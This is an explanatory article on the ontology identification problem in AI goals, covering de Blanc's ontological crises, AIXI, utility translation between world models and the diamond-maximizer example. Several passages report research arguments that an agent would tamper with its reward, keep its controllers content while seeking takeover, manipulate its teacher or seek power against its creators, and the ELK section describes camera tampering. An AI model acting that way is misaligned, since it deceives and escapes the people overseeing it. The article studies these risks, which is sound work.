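# The ontology identification problem and ontological crises in AI goals

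## What is the ontology identification problem, and why does it arise?

The ontology identification problem is the open problem of how to find, inside a planning AI system's model of the world, the things that the system's goal is about. It arises because people have to write the goal in some vocabulary, such as atoms, people or money, while the model may use a quite different one, especially if the system built the model from its own experience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, put the problem on its research agenda under this name in 2014. Peter de Blanc had raised the worry in 2011, when he asked what happens to a system's goal when the system changes its picture of the world.

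De Blanc's example is a machine that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the programmers can write the goal as a rule about atoms. For a simple gas, the rule might take the average kinetic energy of the atoms in the region, convert it into degrees, and give the state a lower score the further the result is from the target. Now suppose the machine replaces classical physics with quantum physics, which predicts better. Atoms are not basic items in the new theory, and the machine's description of the world may not mention them at all. The rule then has no atoms to average over, so it can't score any state, and the machine can't tell a good plan from a bad one. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

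Physicists can speak of temperature in quantum theory because they worked out which quantity in the new theory corresponds to temperature in the old one, but the machine's programmers wrote no instruction for that step.

An *ontology* is the set of things and states from which someone builds a model of the world, such as atoms or positions in a corridor. A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict its observations and the results of its actions. De Blanc treats the two terms almost as synonyms, but two models can share an ontology and still differ on the facts, as when two classical physicists disagree about how warm a room is. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible state or history of the world a number for how good it is. A *latent variable* is a quantity in a world model that the agent infers rather than observes directly. For example, a thermometer reading is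 an observation, while the speed of a particular atom is a latent variable. Ordinary learning changes an agent's estimates of its latent variables. In an ontological crisis, the agent's new world model no longer contains the latent variables its goal was defined in terms of, so the goal is no longer defined.

De Blanc argues that a machine would not be very powerful if we avoided these problems by never letting it change its ontology. Programmers can write a utility function by hand only over an ontology they understand, usually one they designed, and a capable agent will eventually seek a better one. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a MIRI technical report, adds that the world looked Newtonian to scientists of past centuries, and that today's physics may also turn out to be mistaken or incomplete. If machines are to surpass their programmers' scientific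 knowledge, their design should not depend on that knowledge being right.

### AIXI, an agent that cannot have the crisis

AIXI, a well-known design for an idealised agent, avoids ontological crises altogether. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000, eleven years before de Blanc's paper. It needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but theorists use it as a standard for what a perfect learner would do. Hutter (2012) describes it informally in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

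The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action, such as a limb movement, and then receives an input consisting of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. In chess, the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

AIXI begins with no knowledge of its environment. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing its inputs. Each program takes in the agent's actions and computes the observations and rewards that follow. AIXI gives every program a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program with about a millionth, though any serious theory of the world would be longer. Favoring shorter programs is a form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Soares argues that the number of possible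 explanations doubles with every extra bit, so any particular long one should get less probability.

After each cycle, AIXI discards the programs whose output conflicts with what it has received. It then considers every plan up to some horizon, including plans whose later actions depend on later inputs. For each plan, it calculates the total future reward under each remaining program and averages these totals by the programs' weights. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

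*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls this weighted mixture of programs AIXI's "world model", which fits because AIXI uses the mixture to predict. Its ontology is harder to identify because, as Hutter puts it, "Any ontology is implicit in these programs". One program may model atoms and another quantum fields. AIXI never has to examine what a program models, because it uses only the stream of inputs that the program predicts.

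This is why AIXI's goal survives any change of physics. Evidence may rule out the programs that model classical physics and leave those that model quantum physics, but the reward is still a number in the same part of AIXI's input. The camera has the same range of possible images whichever theory is true. De Blanc also observed that the set of possible input sequences is the one part of an agent's ontology that does not change.

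### Why de Blanc and Soares reject goals over observations

De Blanc nevertheless found the approach unsatisfactory. People who build an agent care about how it changes the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. The signal also comes from a system outside the agent, which the agent may try to manipulate.

Soares gives an example in which an agent receives a video stream as input, and its reward is nonzero only when smiling human faces appear in the stream. The designers presumably want people to be happy, but a sufficiently capable agent will very likely put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there.

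Soares considers several obvious repairs. Humans could hand out the rewards themselves and punish any tampering. That may work for a time, but an agent that has learned who controls the reward has a reason to keep those people content while it looks for a way to take over. Better sensors make deception harder, but the agent will still take the easiest route to the reward, and the designers get what they wanted only if that route happens to be achieving the real goal. Soares thinks this is nearly impossible to guarantee, and cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The experiment is good evidence that a search can find routes its designers overlooked. But it involved no agent with a reward channel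 to protect, so Soares relies on argument for the claim that an agent would try to take control of its reward.

Hutter was less worried in 2012. In a list of questions about a robot with AIXI for a brain, he guessed that it would probably not hack its own reward system, because this would be like taking drugs and would lead to death and little reward in the long run. This reasoning applies only to hacks that harm the agent. Putting a photograph in front of a camera does not harm it, and an agent that guards the photograph well can expect full reward for a long time. In the same list, Hutter raised the possibility that the robot would manipulate or threaten its teacher. He has since moved closer to the critics. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that AIXI would arguably seek power even if this harmed its creators, whatever form of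 reward they chose.

Wyeth and Hutter's paper extends AIXI so that designers can supply a utility function in place of the reward. The function assigns a number to each history of actions and inputs, so it too stays well defined when the physics changes. But part of the old objection still applies. Suppose two worlds would send the agent exactly the same inputs in response to the same actions, but one has happy people in front of the camera and the other has a fake. Any function of the history must score them equally. A designer could try a function that estimates from the history whether the faces were real, but this would require a model of what lies behind the inputs and a way to identify which part of the model represents people. Rewarding observations was meant to make that unnecessary.

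### From what the agent sees to what happens

Soares therefore wants to score an agent by what happens rather than what it observes. Others had already leaned this way. A note in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* favours agents whose utility function covers states of affairs over agents that only maximise reward, because the latter may hijack their reward.

Hutter's framework represents "what happens" exactly, as a Turing machine (a simple idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape) paired with the record of all actions and observations exchanged between the machine and the agent. Anyone with both could rerun the machine and recover everything that went on in the simulated world. But people state goals in terms of things like money, efficient flight paths for aircraft or flourishing humans (Soares's examples). The tape has no labels for these, so someone has to find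 them there in order to score the history.

Vague words like "flourishing" are only part of the difficulty. Soares sets vagueness aside by imagining a goal with an exact physical definition, the amount of diamond in the world. Even this goal requires a rule for identifying which patterns on the tape are carbon atoms. The page *ontology identification* on the reference site Arbital also uses the diamond example.

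Such a rule is hard to write because different programs can arrive at the same predictions in different ways. One might store three coordinates for each atom, another might store a wave function, and a third might keep its data in a compressed form that looks like noise. A rule for finding the atoms in one of these programs will return nothing, or nonsense, when applied to the others. AIXI's hypotheses include all of them, and it gives more weight to shorter programs, whether or not a person could read them.

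Another difficulty is the mismatch from the temperature example, where the goal is defined in terms of atoms, which the best available physics may not include. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed and accurate model of a world like ours has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as a model made of atoms has parts that correspond to water. But the correspondence may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". For everyday purposes, nobody needs to decide whether a single molecule of H₂O is water. A utility function, however, has to return a number for every case, and an agent that maximizes that number may well end up in an edge case. Soares offers the correspondence as an intuition, without proof. If an accurate model could contain nothing like an atom, the goal would not refer to anything in that model.

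MIRI's problem is broader than de Blanc's because it also covers agents whose ontology never changes. The temperature machine had a working goal until its model of physics changed. An agent like AIXI doesn't go through such a change, since its hypotheses include quantum programs from the start. But if its goal concerned atoms, it would still need to find them in whichever programs fit its observations. A general method for doing this would also solve the temperature machine's problem.

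### The problem in MIRI's research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) state the problem formally in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Given a world model and a goal stated in some ontology, they ask how one can identify the goal's ontology in the model. They also ask, "What types of world models are amenable to ontology identification?" If designers knew which types are, they could try to build systems that use only those.

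In its agenda, MIRI generally aims to describe a problem exactly before looking for practical solutions. For an agent in the real world, that means specifying which possible realities the agent should consider, how probable each one is, and how to score the agent using a given world model. AIXI uses programs as the possible realities, weights as their probabilities, and rewards as the score. MIRI objects that these choices suit an agent that stands outside its world and cares only about its inputs.

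Ontology identification concerns how an agent scores outcomes. The agenda also includes naturalized induction, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. Soares shows that this is a separate difficulty with the example of a learner that considers only programs that run for at most a certain number of steps per turn. To run them all, the learner must itself take more steps than that, and so must any world in which it runs. The learner therefore gives zero probability to its own existence. Fixing this would not show where to find atoms in a program. According to the agenda, specifying the task of an agent that pursues human goals from inside the world requires progress on both problems.

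Soares and Fallenstein argue that learning goals from labelled examples may not avoid the problem. Labels attached to states of the machine's world model may lose their meaning when its ontology changes. If the labels are attached to observations instead, the machine must first learn how those observations map onto objects in its model, which again involves ontology identification.

Some readers disagreed with starting from this problem. In a forum thread about Peter de Blanc's paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader accepted that the problem was important but thought it involved so many hard philosophical questions that it was premature to search for specific algorithms. A comment on another post, *a sketch of a value learning sovereign*, questions MIRI's priorities more directly. The commenter was more interested in how to infer what people want from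 their behaviour, and expected any solution to that problem to also handle ontology identification, whereas solving ontology identification would not obviously help with inferring wants. That is a fair point when the goal is human values as a whole, but it has less force against the temperature example, where the difficulty remains even though everyone knows what the machine is supposed to do.

The main texts from these years are:

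- **May 2011:** Peter de Blanc, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, which MIRI published under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. It describes the crisis and proposes a way to translate a goal from an old model into a new one.
- **December 2014:** Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda with the formal problem statement.
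- **January 2015:** Soares, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, the supporting report with the fullest version of the argument.
- **February 2015:** an annotated bibliography by Soares, which MIRI (2015) released to accompany the agenda.
- **2015:** Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, on how a system might learn what to value from labelled data.

The agenda is a single paper that has circulated under two titles. It was first released as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. In July 2016, MIRI added a note to its original announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), saying that a forthcoming Springer anthology would carry the paper as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed the title to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning, that it was about to pursue in parallel.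 Both versions state the ontology identification problem in the same words.

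## Can a goal be translated from an old world model to a new one?

A goal written for one world model can carry over to another if something links the states of the two models. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for such a link in how the models behave. He proposed working out which states of the old model each new state corresponds to, and scoring the new state accordingly.

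In practice, he expected programmers to write a utility function for one model and translate it into a family of other models before switching the agent on. The agent would then have a utility function for every model in the family, but not for one that nobody had thought to include. The paper simplifies this to two models, the old one that the goal was written for and the new one that the agent now believes.

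### De Blanc's method

The method applies to what de Blanc calls finite state models, which have a limited number of hidden states that the agent does not observe. At each time step, the agent acts, the model enters a hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each state depends on the action and the previous state, while the probability of each reading depends only on the current state.

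Two kinds of matrix hold these probabilities. For each action, a transition matrix T lists the chance of moving from any state to any other. A single output matrix A lists the chance of each sensor reading in each state. Every column corresponds to one state, and its entries add up to 1. The subscript 0 marks the old model's matrices and 1 marks the new model's. Both models must have the same possible actions and readings.

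A stochastic function φ (phi) links the new model to the old one by giving each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. If U is the old utility function, the new one is U∘φ, which applies φ first and then U. If a new state corresponds to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to an old state worth 0 with probability 0.3, its utility is 7.

Any φ would produce numbers of this sort, so de Blanc set three requirements for a good one:

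- It should depend only on the structure of the two models. The labels on their states should make no difference.
- If the models have identical structure (if they are isomorphic), φ should match each state to its exact counterpart.
- If the models have nearly identical structure, φ should come close to such a matching.

Only the last of these is useful in practice, since an agent whose new model is identical to the old one has no crisis. De Blanc argued that it applies because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble that reality and therefore the other. This is plausible for two models of a corridor but less obvious for classical and quantum physics, which can predict the same thermometer reading but explain it with very different underlying entities. A later theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which certain latent variables can be translated from one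 model to another.

To measure how close φ comes to an exact matching, de Blanc added a second map from old states back to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, either model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call bisimulation. For example, there are two ways to predict what happens if the agent moves left from some state of the new model. We can apply the new model's own transition matrix, or we can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the old model's transition matrix, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The better the maps, the closer the two predictions. The same test works in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

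De Blanc scored each comparison by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an approximate probability distribution is from a true one. When the true outcome is certain, as it always is in his example, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of one half costs about 0.69, and a probability of zero costs infinity. The best pair of maps is the one with the lowest total, where D stands for the divergence and the sums run over all actions:

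Σ D(T₁ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀φ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ ‖ φT₁φ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The two sensor terms here follow de Blanc's prose rather than his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ instead of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ instead of A₁φ⁻¹. Those longer products are undefined because the matrix sizes don't match. In his example, φ⁻¹ has four columns and A₀φ has three rows.

A reader in the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* liked the general approach but found much of it unexplained, including the choice of this measure, which gives different answers depending on which distribution counts as true. De Blanc specifies that each model's own matrices count as true and the detours as approximations, but he gives no reason for preferring this measure to others. The choice affects the result because the infinite penalty excludes any pair of maps that makes a real outcome impossible.

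### The corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places, labeled W, X, Y and Z from left to right. The agent can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so Z has a utility of 1 and the other places have 0.

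The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places, numbered 1 to 5. De Blanc thought the most plausible goal was still the right end. One could make a strained case for place 4, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. Any other goal seemed counterintuitive to him.

He looked for the maps by hill-climbing, in which a program starts from random values, makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score. Such a search can stop at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a better solution exists elsewhere. His program found several of these. The best of 10 runs gave the following φ:

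| New place | W (left end) | X | Y | Z (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under U∘φ, place 5 has utility 1 and the other places have utility 0. The agent still aims for the right-hand end, as de Blanc thought it should.

Most of these numbers follow from the sensor readings and the transitions between places. Only Z produces the "right end" reading, so matching place 5 to anything else would predict the wrong reading. X and Y produce the same reading, but X is one step from the left end, as place 2 is, so X is the better match for place 2. Place 3 is two steps from both ends. The old corridor has no such place, so φ divides place 3 between X and Y.

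The backward map sends W to place 1 and Z to place 5. It sends X to place 2 with probability 0.715 and to place 3 with probability 0.270, and Y to place 4 with probability 0.715 and to place 3 with probability 0.283. If X and Y always went to places 2 and 4, the penalty would be infinite, because going through the old model could never lead to place 3, but an agent that steps right from place 2 always arrives there.

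De Blanc remarked that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is fair for the old corridor, where X returns to itself with probability 0.851 and Y with probability 0.856. (One entry in that matrix is a misprint. It gives the probability that Y comes back as W as 0.137, which makes the column add up to 1.136. The correct value is about 0.001.)

The remark is too favorable for the new corridor. Places 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715, but the middle place does so with probability 0.276 and is more likely to come back as place 2 (0.360) or place 4 (0.355). Some loss is inevitable when five places are mapped through four, but the old model is a poor guide to the middle of the new corridor. An agent that steps left from place 3 is certain to reach place 2, yet multiplying out de Blanc's figures for the mapping through the old model gives a probability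 of 0.355 for place 2 and 0.510 for the left end.

### Other goals in the same corridor

De Blanc tried only one goal, but his φ can translate any other goal for the old corridor. The last three rows of this table are new calculations from his figures and do not appear in his paper.

| Goal | Utilities of W, X, Y, Z | Utilities of places 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
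| Keep away from both ends | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.999, 1, 0 |
| Be at the second place from the left | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0 |
| Be as far to the right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |

The goal of keeping away from the ends translates almost perfectly, but the goal of being at the second place from the left does not. The programmers may have wanted the agent one step from the left end, in which case only place 2 should count. Or they may have wanted it a third of the way along, which in the new corridor falls between places 2 and 3. They had no reason to choose between these under the old model, and the translated utilities don't determine which one they meant.

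The compromise also changes what the agent does. It has no action for standing still, so away from the ends it must keep moving. In the old corridor, it did equally well stepping back and forth between X and either neighbour. In the new one, if it adds up its utility over time, it does better moving between places 2 and 3 than between places 2 and 1, a preference nobody gave it.

Translating the last goal has a similar effect. It keeps the order of the places, but the steps between them are no longer equal. In the old corridor, an agent at X or Y was indifferent between staying there and taking an even gamble on the two neighbouring places. In the new corridor, it would take that gamble at place 4 but refuse it at place 2.

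The goal in de Blanc's experiment is easy to translate because the agent can tell directly from its sensors whether it has achieved the goal. It is at the right end exactly when it sees the right end. A goal defined over observations, a kind he had rejected, would still have worked after the discovery of the fifth place, without any map. So his experiment doesn't test the kind of goal he designed the method for.

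States that the agent could never tell apart are a more serious problem. Suppose both models include a world with happy people and a world with a perfect imitation of them, and the two worlds have the same transitions and readings. A φ that swaps these worlds gets the same score as one that doesn't, because the score doesn't depend on their labels. An agent with the swapped map would value the imitations. The method could avoid this only if some action would eventually reveal the imitation.

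### Limits of the method

De Blanc wanted to open the subject and hoped others would find better solutions. He called his method ad hoc, and noted that it covers only one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. A model that describes a room with 20 yes-or-no facts has over a million possible states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. He left several extensions to others, including continuous models, time steps of different sizes, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

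De Blanc also had doubts about his setup, which treats uncertainty about which model is right separately from uncertainty about which state the world is in. He suggested that one might instead use a single model, give utilities to only some of its states, and have the agent generalise to the rest, but he did not say how. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares considered another approach for systems that learn their goals from labelled examples. When such a system finds a better model, it could reinterpret the original examples in the new model's terms. Soares found this promising, but thought it needed new ideas before anyone could come close to formalising it.

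Some translations are much easier than others. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers have treated several different problems as one. The easiest cases have a bridge law, a statement that connects terms from both theories, such as the one linking heat to the motion of molecules. Translation is harder when one old category corresponds to many things in the new model. Pain, for example, may be one physical state in a human and another in a chimpanzee. De Blanc's φ can represent this, since many new states can map to the same old one.

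Pärnpuu also discusses goals whose object turns out not to exist, such as finding a sister one doesn't have. De Blanc's method cannot reveal such a failure, because every column of φ adds up to 1 and so every new state gets a utility, however badly the models match. A high total divergence would be a warning sign, but de Blanc did not give a threshold.

A bad translation may be worse than none. Pärnpuu reproduces a typology by the AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong, who saw no danger in an AI that could no longer understand the world at all. He thought the most dangerous crisis was one that adds a lot of noise to the utility function, because people would find the change difficult to detect. These judgments are informal, but the corridor offers a mild example. An agent that steps between places 2 and 3 looks much like one that is doing what its programmers asked.

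*Ontological Crises* (2018), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, points out that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. The corridor is one of these, so de Blanc could check his answer. Armstrong made a related point in the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). He said that a car in a new colour is plainly still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it can be quite unclear what to do.

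### Ontological crises in humans

De Blanc ended by asking what cognitive algorithms people use to reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. He asked partly because the answer might help with building agents that pursue human values.

The usual example is a believer who loses faith in God. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *ontological crisis*, such a person's goals may suddenly become obsolete or even meaningless, and the person then has to rebuild them. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing but still wants to help the poor, and now justifies this by the common good. He adds that people usually have several motives for what they do. Someone may refuse to steal out of honesty, fear of punishment and the memory of being robbed, so losing one of these reasons changes little. An agent with a single utility function defined over a single ontology has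 no other motives to fall back on.

Wei Dai (2012), in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, doubted that losing faith is a severe ontological crisis, if it is one at all. He argued that a world of gods, oneself, other people and inanimate matter is not very different from the same world without the gods, especially compared with a world of microscopic particles. One commenter disagreed, arguing that it is far harder to learn that something is not real than to learn that it is not fundamental. Another noted that if avoiding God's displeasure outranks everything else, a person's other preferences hardly ever affect their choices, but must suddenly determine all of them once the person stops believing in God. Both replies suggest that the size of a crisis depends on how much of the goal depended on what was lost, as well as on how much the ontology changed.

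Dai's example is a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its world model and utility function are both defined in terms of everyday objects. When a prankster replaces the world model with one based on particle physics, the robot crashes.

Dai argued that humans have world models much like the robot's original one. We treat ourselves, other people and inanimate things as basic, and pain as if it were a tag attached to a person. Yet learning physics doesn't make us crash. Dai's explanation is that we keep our old model and our values, and add rules for consulting physics in particular situations. An engineer can use quantum theory to design a chip without deciding which movements of particles amount to pain.

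If Dai is right, humans mostly avoid the translation that de Blanc wanted to learn from them. Dai also doubted that avoiding it would keep working in a future where minds have many copies or merge into groups without clear boundaries. One commenter saw no current crisis and asked for a serious practical example. Someone replied with two questions people already face about which physical systems a familiar concept covers: when a fetus or baby becomes able to feel pain, and whether animals can.

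Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave a later answer in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. He describes someone who learns that heat is disordered kinetic energy and could conclude that warmth was never real. He recommends imagining the sensation of warmth whenever one thinks of that energy, so that the old feelings attach to the new model. This may well help a person who feels that science has taken something away. But it depends on the person already knowing what warmth corresponds to, and nobody has a comparable answer for pain.

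Another commenter on Dai's post proposed a way to get the correspondence without searching for it. The world already produces our mental picture of it through our senses, and our values already judge that picture, so combining the two steps gives a rule that goes from the world to a value judgment. In de Blanc's terms, perception would serve as φ. But perception can be wrong, so Soares's photograph of smiling faces would again score as well as real ones.

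Dai hoped for a general algorithm that could take an agent from any ontology to any other, but took seriously the possibility that none exists. Evolution put our world models together haphazardly, so there may be no translation principled enough to satisfy people who dislike arbitrary moral choices. One commenter instead expected there to be too many translations. If we require only that the robot still collects change in the kind of house it was built for, a great many translations qualify, and further requirements might never narrow them down to one.

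## Why is it hard to tell even an all-powerful computer to make diamonds?

Nobody has exactly defined the goals of the robot that collects change or the believer who loses faith, so it is hard to tell how much of their trouble comes from the new ontology and how much from the vagueness of the goal. Making diamond is a goal without that vagueness. In the Arbital page *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a program that, run on a large enough computer, would create about as much diamond as is physically possible.

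He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. An early version of the page said three other carbon atoms, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, questioned this. Carbon atoms bonded to three others make graphite, the material in pencil lead, so a machine built to that definition would have made graphite instead of diamond.

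The diamond example was meant to show that alignment is hard even when the goal is simple. An exact goal removes the problem of conveying complicated human values, and unlimited computing power removes the need for efficiency. Yudkowsky then simplified the problem further by considering an "unreflective" diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer outside the world it acts on and meets no other agents able to predict it. He thought it plausible that ontology identification was the main remaining difficulty. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the problem people really care about.

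### AIXI has no label for diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* starts from AIXI, whose programs can represent the world in so many ways that no general rule will find the diamonds in all of them. In an extreme case, a program might predict well by simulating a huge universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, then giving that civilisation a motive to predict AIXI's next input. To learn how much diamond a plan would produce, the utility function would have to find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and pick out its concept of diamond. Even this would fail if the civilisation had no such concept, or had not already worked out the amount of diamond in AIXI's world. The case is far-fetched, but AIXI considers every program, so a rule for reading all its hypotheses has to cover it.

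### AIXI-atomic and the giant computer

An obvious repair is to choose the format in advance. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, like physicists around 1900. They store each atom as an object with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. Arbital calls the resulting agent AIXI-atomic. All its hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms in this format, so it can count the diamond in any future it considers.

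Classical physics gets some familiar things wrong (it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited ultraviolet light), so the thought experiment adds whatever patches the simulations need to match what the programmers have seen. It also assumes that the agent knows where its own computer sits in each simulated universe and how simulated light turns into webcam data.

Then the agent finds evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. All its hypotheses describe universes of classical atoms, which have no nuclei, but such a universe can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest explanation left is that an enormous computer made of atoms is simulating a quantum world and sending the results to the webcam. This seems silly to us because we can consider explanations that AIXI-atomic can't.

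The agent will now try to maximise diamond in the outer universe, which contains the computer. Diamonds in our world are only data in the simulation, so the agent does not value them. Arbital does not predict what the agent would do, and it is hard to guess.

Letting the agent consider quantum hypotheses does not help if the utility function stays the same. The function finds no type-6 objects in a quantum world, so it scores every outcome there as zero. As an example with invented figures, suppose the agent is almost certain that the world is quantum, with a one-in-a-million chance that it is atomic, and has two plans.

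| Plan | Score if the world is quantum | Score if the world is atomic | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build diamond factories | 0 | 10 | 0.000010 |
| Demolish diamond factories | 0 | 11 | 0.000011 |

The agent demolishes the factories. More evidence for quantum physics won't change this choice, because making the atomic world another million times less likely shrinks both expected utilities by the same factor. The quantum column adds the same amount to every plan, so the agent chooses as it would if it gave quantum worlds no probability at all. De Blanc's temperature machine was stuck because its rule gave it no score, whereas an agent that gets a score of zero keeps acting for the sake of a world that almost certainly doesn't exist.

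Learning the goal from examples can fail in the same way. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines programmers who label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. They look at the system's first world model and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. When the system moves to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon. The system is then indifferent between all outcomes under its leading hypothesis, so its actions depend on the slight chance that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere.

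Programmers today would start from quantum physics and might avoid this particular failure, but that physics may be incomplete too. If a design would fail catastrophically if current physics were wrong, Arbital advises its designers to at least state prominently that they are assuming current physics is right.

### Utility rebinding

A sensible agent that learned about nuclei would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, and would count those from then on. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding*, and according to its page, nobody had even a candidate formula for it. That is a little unfair to de Blanc, whose map between models is a candidate, and the amount of computation it takes wouldn't matter to an agent with unlimited computing power. But his map can leave open which of several goals the programmers meant, as in the corridor example.

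A real agent would need rebinding long before it discovered any new physics. It would not have enough computing power to model everything atom by atom, so it would use a model with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. It would also keep looking for more efficient ways to store information. Suppose it had been storing a diamond as a list of atoms and found that a volume and a lattice spacing were enough. A function that counts type-6 objects would then return zero, even though the agent's beliefs about diamond had not changed.

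This makes the problem much less exotic than the story about quantum physics suggests. One place to start is to have the goal refer to diamond at a higher level of the map, where it might survive changes lower down. According to Arbital's page, nobody had yet proposed a way to do probability theory with such maps, even with infinite computing power, and a method for just two levels would be major progress. Soares thought any research on how systems build multi-level models from sense data could help.

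### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Even with a good rebinding method, the agent may have to decide what is valuable. Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it can see that some carbon atoms have two more than usual. These carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds but are heavier and radioactive. If the agent's goal was defined only in terms of "carbon atoms", it doesn't specify whether these count.

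Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it covers every isotope of carbon. He could include that clause because he knew about isotopes, which programmers in 1900 would not have. Today's programmers likewise can't write clauses for distinctions that nobody has discovered.

The choice seems arbitrary for carbon, but Arbital compares it to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees. Someone who values "people" as whole, basic things runs into trouble when they learn that minds are made of parts. Chimpanzees have some of the parts, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but lack others, such as recursive language. We could know all the facts about their brains and still disagree about how much to care about them. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will imply an answer, even if nobody thought about chimpanzees when writing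 it.

Arbital suggests separating the formal part of the problem from these edge cases. One question is how an agent should rebind "carbon" if carbon had only one isotope. Another is how the agent should notice doubtful cases and refer them to someone.

### Does an automatic solution need to know our values?

The LessWrong post *Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) argues that a fully automatic method of ontology identification would have to get knowledge of our values from nowhere. The post responds to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which considers a model that predicts what cameras will show. In the post's example, a diamond sits in a vault. A plan can look good on camera because it tampers with the camera, and the model's internal calculations may reflect the tampering even though its predicted images don't. The aim is to find a "reporter",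 a program that reads those calculations and reports whether the diamond is really there.

The post defines an automated ontology identifier as a method that finds such a reporter from human answers to easy cases, for example plans that move only one of the vault's mechanical parts. The reporter must never output yes when the true answer is no, and must output yes in at least one case outside the easy set. Since that new yes is certain to be right, the researchers can add it to the easy set, train another reporter and repeat. If they can always find a suitable reporter, the process cannot stop before one answers every case correctly. The post does not prove that the process would reach that point.

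Some of those cases would require people to extend their concepts. In the comments, one of the authors describes surgery that turns a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its reversed biology could not use any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. Whether the reversal matters depends on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the training answers contained nothing about that. The authors conclude that no identifier could work from a finite set of easy answers, though they had no formal proof.

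One commenter suggested that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in doubtful cases, and a planner could then choose only plans with a clear yes. The authors had anticipated something like this and argued that knowing when to stop also requires knowing our values. Another commenter pointed out that the post begins with cases that have an objective answer, but later includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. The larger the set of cases, the less plausible it is that a suitable predictor always exists, so strange results are unsurprising when we assume one does.

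This second reply seems to me the stronger.

It bears on the assumption the argument depends on, because if suitable predictors run out at some point, the process ends there without any knowledge of values. Another reply was that people reliably learn each other's concepts from few examples. But people also have similar brains and want similar things, so this doesn't show that the examples alone are enough.

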